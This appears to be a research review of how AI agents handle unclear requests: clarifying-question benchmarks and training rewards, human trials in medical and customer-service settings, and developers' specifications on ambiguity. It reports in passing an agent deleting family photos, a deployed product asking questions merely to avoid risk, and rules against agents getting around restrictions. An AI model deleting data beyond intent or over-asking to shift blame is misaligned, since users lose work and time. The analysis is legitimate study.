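Agents may be worse at asking about some kinds of fact than others. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much better agents would do if they received the information they asked for. The answers would mainly help them finish tasks, and would do little to stop them breaking constraints. Yet agents did better on SWE-Bench Pro when the researchers told them the constraints without being asked. Agents may not ask about a rule until they have broken it.

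### A separate agent that looks for gaps

Most agents decide whether to ask while they are also trying to finish the task. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) assigned the search for missing information and the coding to different agents. They tested this on real software faults with details removed from the reports. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the multi-agent system fixed 69.40% of the faults, compared with 61.20% for a single agent. The improvement closed the gap with agents that had complete instructions, and the system asked most of its questions on the harder problems.

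Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tried the same approach on short programming problems with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored the agents' questions against a list of questions that mattered, using F1, which combines precision and recall as HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 does. The separate gap detector averaged 27.3% and ordinary prompting 25.3%. This suggests that adding a second agent does not by itself produce much better questions, though it doesn't contradict Edwards and Schuster, who measured finished repairs.

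Fang and colleagues' method, CONTRA, checks whether the answer to a question would change the program. It lists many possible questions, then discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if at least two programs for one answer agree on an output and at least two for the other agree on a different output. Requiring agreement reduces the chance that a single bug will make a pointless question look important.

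This is a practical version of the decision-theory rule that a question has no value if the answer would not change what the agent does. CONTRA averaged 41.2%, well above the other methods, though more than half of its questions matched no new item on the list. It also suits short programs better than tasks such as clearing a folder, which an agent can't safely try six times.

### Unsure about the request or unsure about the task

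An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure what to buy because the shop sells hundreds of similar ones, or because the customer hasn't mentioned a colour. Asking the customer would settle the colour but would not make the search easier. A single confidence score doesn't show which problem the agent has.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents give two scores at every step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seemed. The incompleteness score ran from 0, for a request with one correct interpretation, to 1, for a request that lacked critical details. If it reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

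Matsnev compared this method with agents that reported a single score, after removing details from half the requests in a shopping test and a household test. Across five models, the average F1 for asking about the incomplete requests rose from 0.18 to 0.46 in shopping and from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks. Because half the requests were incomplete, an agent that always asked would score about 0.67, but it would also ask needlessly about every complete request.

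The extra reporting may distract agents from the task. Across five benchmarks, average success fell from 28.6% with one score to 27.0% with two, a drop that could be chance. But GPT-5.1's success fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a test with simulated websites, where Matsnev had removed nothing from the requests. In tasks where only the new method failed, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next. The agents were also overconfident throughout, so developers can't treat their scores as probabilities. Matsnev concludes that developers should train models to make this distinction instead of prompting for it.

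### Rewarding a question for what its answer adds

Training a model to ask questions requires a way to score them. Rewarding only the final answer gives no credit for a good question followed by a careless mistake, while rewarding every question encourages too many questions.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) scores a clarifying question by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model on questions about financial tables. For example, someone might ask for a company's operating loss carryforward when the table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o plays the user, who knows which year they meant but not the figure.

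1. The model makes five attempts at each question, and can ask the user up to three clarifying questions per attempt.
2. After each reply, a frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it. The clarifying question earns 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio, within fixed limits.
3. At the end, the attempt earns up to 1 point for how closely its answer matches the correct one. It gains 0.3 if it asked about an ambiguous question. It loses 0.3 if it failed to ask about an ambiguous question or asked about a clear one.
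4. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned more than the average for that question.

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for the clarifying question is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. A vague request for more context that leaves the probability at 0.2 gets no reward. Without the penalty for asking about clear questions, a model can learn to ask just to avoid risk, as one deployed product did.

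Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed. The answer score is the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, with a maximum of 1.

| What training rewarded | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Answer and information gained | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
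| Answer and asking at the right time | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The points for asking at the right time did the most to make the model ask, and the points for information made its questions more useful. The copy that scores the questions also has to stay frozen. When the model being trained scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607, probably because the scoring standard kept changing as the model learned.

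The full version still asks too often. About 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 questions the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Around 60% of its requests would be unnecessary. With the same training, another model, Gemma-2-9B, made far fewer unnecessary requests, asking about 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be luck.

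CIGAsk also depends on the user's replies. When a much weaker model played the user, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677 and the model asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues checked eight of the weaker user's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. In one case, the user meant the first two quarters but replied "Fiscal Year 2019". A sensible question gets little or no reward when the reply is wrong, so unreliable users can train a model to ask less often.

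*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. The reward is higher when the customer's reply makes their true goal more probable, and zero if the model asks nothing. The simulated customer gives details only in response to specific questions, because a customer who volunteered everything would make vague questions look useful.

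Across five agents, the trained questioner raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task, and the average task took only 0.3 more steps in total. A larger, untrained questioner asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. In a test with one agent, Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. Success fell from 15.4% without questions to 13.2%, so a question that a language model rates as good isn't necessarily useful. With only 165 test tasks, the smaller differences may not be reliable.

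Both methods require advance knowledge of what the user wanted, and CIGAsk also requires a label for whether each question was ambiguous. Benchmarks include this information, but logs of real requests usually don't.

### The case against asking

Critics of clarifying questions point out that someone who delegates a task wants to stop thinking about it. Shneiderman's complaint that requests for permission interrupt people's thinking applies equally to clarifying questions. The person may also be in a meeting or asleep. Li and colleagues noted when they designed SWE-Clar that clients may be unable to give continuous feedback during a long project.

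Delay can outweigh the benefit of an answer. Suppose a task takes an agent an hour, its favoured reading is 90% likely to be right, and a wrong guess means doing the work again. Guessing wastes six minutes on average, while waiting for a reply might waste two hours. If the work is easy to undo, the agent could send the question and carry on with its favoured reading in the meantime. Waiting for an answer can also make a system more open to malicious instructions, according to *ASPI* (2026), so the system should check the answer as it would any other signal.

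Experiments support another complaint, that agents ask for things they could have worked out or that the person doesn't know. When Fang and colleagues removed the step that discards questions the request already answers, the share of GPT-5-mini's questions that matched something new on the list fell from 36% to 26%. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found in *Asking What Matters* that agents fixing software often did no better, and sometimes did worse, as they asked more questions. Irrelevant or unusable replies may cancel out the benefit of useful ones.

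To address this, they trained a small model to ask about information that affects the result and a user could realistically supply. Someone who reports a fault can usually say which web address appears in the error message, but not which piece of internal logic failed. A coding agent fixed about 37% of faults with either this model's questions or GPT-5's, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Much of the burden on users therefore comes from poor questions, which training can reduce.

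Critics can also argue that an agent should act on a stated assumption instead of asking, for example by archiving the reports and telling the person which cut-off it used. The person would get a result at once and have to reply only if the guess was wrong. They may also find it easier to correct a visible result than to answer an abstract question. Fang and colleagues' plugin for the coding tool Claude Code takes a related approach by reporting which decisions in a program still need the user's input.

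The timing study provides indirect evidence about this approach, because an agent that works on an assumption until someone corrects it is much like one that receives the missing fact partway through. A correction near the end still brought most of the benefit on the software repairs, but a late correction to the goal brought none on the short tool tasks. Stating an assumption is therefore a good substitute for a question when the agent can revise its work, provided that the person reads the assumption and objects if it is wrong, which the simulated users in these experiments never had to do.

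Getting the right fact at the right time nearly doubled success on some tasks, so the experiments don't support a general rule against asking. But they measure only the benefit of asking, because simulated users reply immediately and don't lose their train of thought.

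## Trials with real people

Simulated users read everything an agent writes and usually describe their problem more fully than people do. Trials with real people show what happens without those advantages. Medicine suits these trials because doctors can agree on the right answers in advance.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

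The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's in Britain. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models.

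| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants with a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | About 43% |

The 48% is an upper limit based on the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition, which were 1.76 times those of participants with a model. Participants with a model were clearly worse at naming conditions, although the abstract describes them as "no better than the control group" on both measures. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action.

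The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then named one in less than 34.5% of their final answers, so the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Clarifying questions could reduce the first loss but would do little about the second. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a participant who copied down everything the model mentioned would have scored much better.

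Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The models made mistakes too. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

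In one example, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to the emergency room. The scenario described bleeding around the brain, so the first reply could have been fatal for a real patient. Only the second participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, which justified more urgent advice. GPT-4o could have asked the first participant how the headache began, but it guessed without saying so.

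The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time the study appeared in February 2026. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4o in the study, and its spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help with symptoms that people leave out, but the higher rate doesn't show that people now make better decisions.

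People with more medical knowledge may benefit more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students could probably judge the model's suggestions better than members of the public, though the two trials also used different cases.

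### Simulated patients and customers

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip an important stage because they start with well-described cases, while patients often start with a vague worry. Bean and colleagues' results support this. The team tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several instances a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

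Testing with simulated patients does not fully solve this problem, even though they have to describe their symptoms in conversation. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, better than people did on both measures.

Researchers can't correct for the better performance of simulated patients by subtracting a fixed amount, because the difference varied by scenario. Simulated patients were no more likely to name the right conditions in the scenarios where people did, and the relationship was weak for the course of action. Simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

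Customer service shows a similar gap. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

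The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by being polite and giving their details early. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. A simulated customer might give a name, email address, order number and date in one message, while a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah" and leave the agent to find out the rest.

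Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

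These results weaken the benchmark evidence on clarifying questions, but they don't show how large the error is. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to programming, and some simulated users, such as the one in HiL-Bench, are less helpful than many people would be. A comparison between two agents may still hold if both are tested with the same simulated user, but researchers need to check the ranking by testing the agents with people.

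### Assistants that ask

In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to consider where a conversation is heading. For each possible reply, the training program simulates the next few turns with a language model playing the user. It then scores the conversation on how well it meets the user's goal, how much text the user has to deal with, and how engaging it is. A question can therefore score highly even though it doesn't immediately produce useful text.

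The CollabLLM study had 201 people each write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each person worked with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model it was based on, or that same model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. With CollabLLM, 56.9% of people rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% with the ordinary model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time.

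CollabLLM's users also spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant had only been prompted to ask questions. These two figures imply that people were about 6% slower with the prompted assistant than with the ordinary model. One person complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over", although CollabLLM also asked someone to repeat information.

This is encouraging because CollabLLM learned from simulated users and still helped real ones. However, people rated their own documents, so the trial doesn't show whether other readers would have found them better. *CollabBench* (2026) gives another reason for caution about ratings. In its study with 15 people, removing the part of training that rewarded warmth barely changed how quickly they finished household tasks with the assistant, but they rated the assistant much lower.

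People's willingness to answer questions also depends on where the questions appear. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested health assistants on people's own medical concerns. In one small study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before it answered. In another, the questions appeared inside long answers, and only one of ten participants answered them directly. One participant described the questions as "just questions for me to ask myself".

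The researchers therefore put the questions and the answer in separate columns, and 130 people compared this version with an ordinary assistant. They preferred the new version for its helpfulness and its fit to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. Because the new version changed both the layout and the assistant's behaviour, the study can't separate their effects. It also didn't measure whether the medical information was correct.

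### Feeling understood

Satisfaction can be misleading, as Zheng and colleagues showed in an experiment on how clarifying questions affect checking. Each of the 180 participants made three everyday decisions with the help of an assistant. Its answer met every requirement in one case and broke a requirement in the other two. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant could ask whether participants wanted to install it themselves, respect that choice, and still recommend a plan that took two weeks.

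| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Questions made people more willing to accept correct and faulty answers by similar amounts, so they didn't become much better at telling the two apart. Whether this does harm depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose that accepting a correct answer gains 10, accepting a faulty one loses 40, and asking for changes is worth 0. If the assistant is right with probability p, the extra acceptance changes the average result by

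10 × 0.15 × p − 40 × 0.13 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above about 78%. Questions can also make the answer itself better, which this calculation leaves out.

Part of the difference in acceptance is harmless, because without questions the assistant chose at random between the participant's possible preferences, which gave people more reason to ask for changes. More worryingly, people who had answered questions pointed out only 23% of the errors in the parts of the answer that the questions had covered, compared with 37% of the errors in other parts. An agent that asks which old reports to delete may therefore need to show the final list and repeat the conditions the list had to meet, because the person may assume that the agent has understood those conditions.

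### Mouse movements and gaze

Questions take up people's time, and few people volunteer ratings. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users click buttons such as thumbs-up. They studied whether a reward model could learn from what people do while they read.

Researchers collected 1,336 questions from 59 online workers, recording the workers' mouse movements and using webcams to estimate where they looked. In about half the tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. The researchers trained reward models to predict which answer a worker would prefer, then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

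| What the reward model used | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain in quality score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse, gaze and text length | 64% | 0.19 |

The text alone did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. People tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and read more of it, and this showed in their mouse activity because they had to scroll through long answers.

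The rise from 55% to 64% is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements from all their data, including the examples they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61%.

Mouse and gaze data show what workers attend to and prefer, not whether an answer is correct. The researchers deliberately chose topics that the workers didn't know well, so a worker might read an answer carefully and prefer it despite a serious mistake. More data of this kind would not remove that systematic error.

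Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Their results only weakly support using a webcam, since adding gaze data slightly improved the predictions but made the trained models worse. Mouse tracking is more useful and needs no camera, so people may not notice it.

### What short trials leave out

Trials with people can be inexpensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total, though this excludes the doctors' and researchers' time. Delay was a bigger problem, because 16 months passed between the end of data collection and publication. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

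Most of these trials also used invented situations. Someone with a real headache may describe it more carefully than a paid participant, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Adam Mahdi, the medical study's senior author, compares tests with real users to clinical trials of new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). But clinical trials usually follow patients after treatment, while Zheng and colleagues' participants typically finished in 17 minutes.

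Tracking participants for longer can change a trial's conclusion. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of 2,302 participants in which people discussed their health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Later, 75% of them said they had followed its advice, but it had not improved their well-being.

The trials of assistants that ask questions were also too short to show how people's habits change. Someone may answer an agent's first question about a shared folder carefully and say yes to the fiftieth without reading it. They may also learn to write clearer requests, so that the agent has less to ask.

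## What developers tell their models to do with unclear requests

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could lead them to approve everything automatically. Anthropic has published a similar document, called a constitution, for Claude, and Microsoft has drafted one for its own models.

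These documents are evidence of what developers want, but models often behave differently. OpenAI writes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, points out that the same caveat applies to the newest version, from October 2026.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI classes this risk as a misunderstanding of the task, and says the model should prevent it by working out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and asking questions where appropriate. It lists execution errors separately, for cases where the model understands the task but carries it out badly. The deletion of Nick Davidov's family photos began with a very similar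 request but looks like an execution error.

The October 2026 version of the Model Spec no longer separates misunderstandings from execution errors, such as faulty scripts. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new list covers manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. Mowshowitz would have kept the old distinction, with good reason, since questions can prevent misunderstandings but backups are more useful against faulty scripts.

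OpenAI tells its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, using context and background knowledge to infer what the person is trying to achieve. It also tells them to ask for confirmation before doing anything with serious consequences when a user seems to have forgotten a "not" or contradicted themselves. But the models must not pursue goals that the user hasn't stated and that don't follow from the instructions. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say, but it must not message the colleague itself.

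If the user's intent is still unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" where it can, state its assumptions and ask questions "as appropriate". It should assume that the user wants roughly what a reasonable person would want, which rules out trivial questions. OpenAI is more specific about instructions that a model comes across in files or web pages during a task:

- If an instruction clearly has nothing to do with the task, the model ignores it.
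- If the user clearly intended it and the risk is low, the model follows it.
- If the user might have intended it but it could do serious damage, the model asks.
- Otherwise, the model acts on its best guess and "loudly" points out the assumption in its final answer.

This resembles Horvitz's scheme of acting, asking or doing nothing, but without numerical thresholds.

The right response also depends on how people are using the model. In a chat, the user can correct a wrong guess in the next message, so a guess with a stated assumption often works well. When a developer builds the model into other software, the output may go to a program that requires a precise format, and the model may have no information about whether a person will see it. A clarifying question could then break the program without reaching anyone who can answer.

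For long tasks, OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which covers what the agent may do, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent proposes non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings, then asks for corrections before it books anything. This settles several uncertainties in a single message. The agent must stop when the agreed time runs out, and it needs permission to go beyond the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest.

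Within that scope, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, ideally without the user's help. Before an irreversible step, it might make a backup or do a trial run. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead, so a user who does want them deleted has to ask again. The instruction to delete was quite clear, so here OpenAI is protecting people from instructions they may regret as well as from misunderstandings.

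### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI added its rules on scope and side effects in September 2025, when it was releasing agents that could act on people's behalf, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The latest revision gives more weight to intent, with "faithfulness to human intent" now the first of the five values around which OpenAI has organised the document. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models which take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

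When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. KIberblick describes OpenAI's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed. The user's instruction is clear, but they gave it before the details changed and might not want it to apply to this bill.

The revision also limits what a model may infer from earlier conversations. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it concluded, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a permanent preference. If someone once asked an agent to archive reports more than two years old, the agent could use that as a clue to what "old" means in a later request, but an explicit instruction such as "older than five years" takes priority.

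Another change weakens a protection, at least on paper. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has moved the rule on side effects from the "root" level, which users and developers can't override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but cites Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already authorise. The change could matter more in a shared folder, where the person who tells the model to delete reports without asking may not be the one who needs them.

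### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

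Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the standards the person takes for granted. Someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The same person probably expects the program to stay in its current language and would never think to say so. Claude should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

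Anthropic would prefer Claude to raise doubts about a task before starting rather than abandon the work midway. Its constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have concerns about rather than stop halfway through. An agent that stops after moving half of a team's reports may leave the team worse off than if it had finished or never begun.

This advice is hard to follow when doubts arise only during the work, as they often did on HiL-Bench. In the folder example, the agent can still follow it by reading the reports and raising any doubts before moving any reports.

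Anthropic recognises that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while continuing with other work, or make choices that are clear and reversible. It says Claude should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action, when confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

### Prompting guides that discourage questions

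Developers who build products on these models add their own instructions, and the model companies publish guides with wording to copy. Some of that wording discourages questions altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025) includes a sample prompt for agents that should work with little supervision. It instructs an uncertain agent to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards, rather than hand the task back.

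The sample prompt's justification for this is that the agent can always adjust later. That is usually true of a draft or a change to code, as the timing experiments on software repairs suggested, but not of an email to a client or a permanently deleted file. The same guide advises developers to set different thresholds for different tools, so that an agent stops to ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before deleting a file than before running a search. A developer who copies the sample prompt without the advice on thresholds gets an agent that guesses in both cases.

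Anthropic's prompting guide has offered developers two sample instructions, one for acting and one for holding back. Under the first, Claude should infer the most useful action when the user's intent is unclear, and look up missing details with its tools instead of guessing. Under the second, it should not change anything until the user clearly asks for changes. The same model may therefore ask a question in one product and go ahead in another, and the user may never see the instruction that caused this.

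The guides don't necessarily contradict the general documents, because both companies let developers adjust a model's default behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A prompt that forbids questions still allows an agent to fill in details, but it makes side effects harder to control. The agent can no longer check with anyone before taking an irreversible step, though it can choose a reversible one instead.

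### Microsoft's draft and tasks that hit a barrier

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's article *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, a model would have to fail a task rather than work around its rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

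Anthropic and OpenAI take similar positions on restrictions that block a task. Anthropic's constitution says it is fine for Claude to report that it can't find a way to do a task as specified, and much better than subverting a safeguard. Mowshowitz notes that the latest version of OpenAI's guidelines tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Under any of these documents, an agent asked to delete old reports should say if some are locked and leave those alone, even if it could delete them through another account.

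However, a rule against working around barriers does little to prevent mistakes on unclear requests when there is no barrier. An agent with permission to delete everything in the folder can delete the wrong reports without breaking the rule.

### The folder request under these documents

Suppose again that someone tells an agent to "clear out the old reports". Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents, the agent should first look for evidence of what the person means, such as a team rule that reports go to the archive after two years. If it finds such a rule, it doesn't need to ask what "old" means. If it finds nothing, it could choose a sensible cut-off, archive the reports older than that, and tell the person how to undo the move. It should ask before permanently deleting anything, unless the person has already made clear that they want permanent deletion.

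The documents leave the harder decisions to the model. Suppose 38 of 40 reports have newer versions, and the other two are old but have no replacement. The agent could archive the 38 and ask about the two, archive all 40 and mention the two, or ask about the whole list. Each choice is defensible under both documents. Neither company says how likely a reading must be before the agent acts on it, or how to weigh a minute of the user's time against a colleague's lost report. OpenAI does tell its models to avoid disrupting people other than the user, which is a reason to consider the colleague but doesn't specify how much weight to give them.

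### Firm rules or judgement

A company could remove much of this uncertainty with a firm rule, such as "always ask before deleting a file". People would know what to expect, which was Shneiderman's main concern about software that infers what they want. OpenAI gives a similar reason for including detailed defaults in the Model Spec. It says a model could in theory derive them from general principles, but doing so every time would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable.

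Firm rules are also easier to test. A tester can check from a log whether an agent asked before it deleted something. To check whether the agent used good judgement, the tester must decide what good judgement would have been, and two testers may disagree. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well models follow the Spec.

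A rule that makes an agent ask can also protect people when the agent is overconfident. With the earlier payoffs for the folder, asking is worth 8 if the answer is reliable. When the agent is sure of its reading and always right, acting is worth 10, so the rule loses 2. When it is equally sure but right only 85% of the time, acting is worth 2.5, so the rule gains 5.5. The rule is therefore worth having if more than about 27% of the agent's confident readings are the kind that are right only 85% of the time.

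The argument for relying on judgement is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. "Always ask before deleting a file" doesn't cover overwriting a report with a blank page, and an agent that applied it mechanically could ask 200 questions about temporary files. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate judgement, although its constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions and acknowledges that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. Anthropic also worries that if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as caring more about covering itself than about helping. By the same reasoning, an agent trained to ask pointless questions might learn that questions are for shifting blame.

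OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on unclear requests than Mowshowitz's general comparison of them suggests. Mowshowitz sees OpenAI's approach as one of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the gap. In that revision, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but also that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked, such as that they might regret sending an angry email, and then leave the decision to them.

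Examples could help a model learn where to draw these lines, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The bill with changed bank details is easy because almost anyone would want the agent to check. An example about the two old reports with no replacement would be more useful, especially if it explained what would have to change for the other choice to be right.

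For permanent deletion, the argument for a firm rule seems stronger. The agent needs judgement most when it has misread the request, but it may be just as confident then as when it is right. A rule based on whether the action can be undone doesn't require the agent to notice its mistake, though the agent must still know whether there is a backup.

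## Records from deployed products

Companies that sell AI products record what people ask for, how the system responds and what people do next. These records cover far more people than any trial, and the tasks are real. But nobody agreed on the right answers in advance, so a log may show that someone was unhappy without showing why.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic sorted 500,000 sessions by the complexity of the user's goal, then counted how often Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification and how often users interrupted it. Both happened more often on complex goals, but requests for clarification increased faster. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest ones.

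It also asked questions more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex goals, it asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.) That ratio is also above two, so the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

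Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for a large sample of stops and interruptions. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
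| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for login details or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

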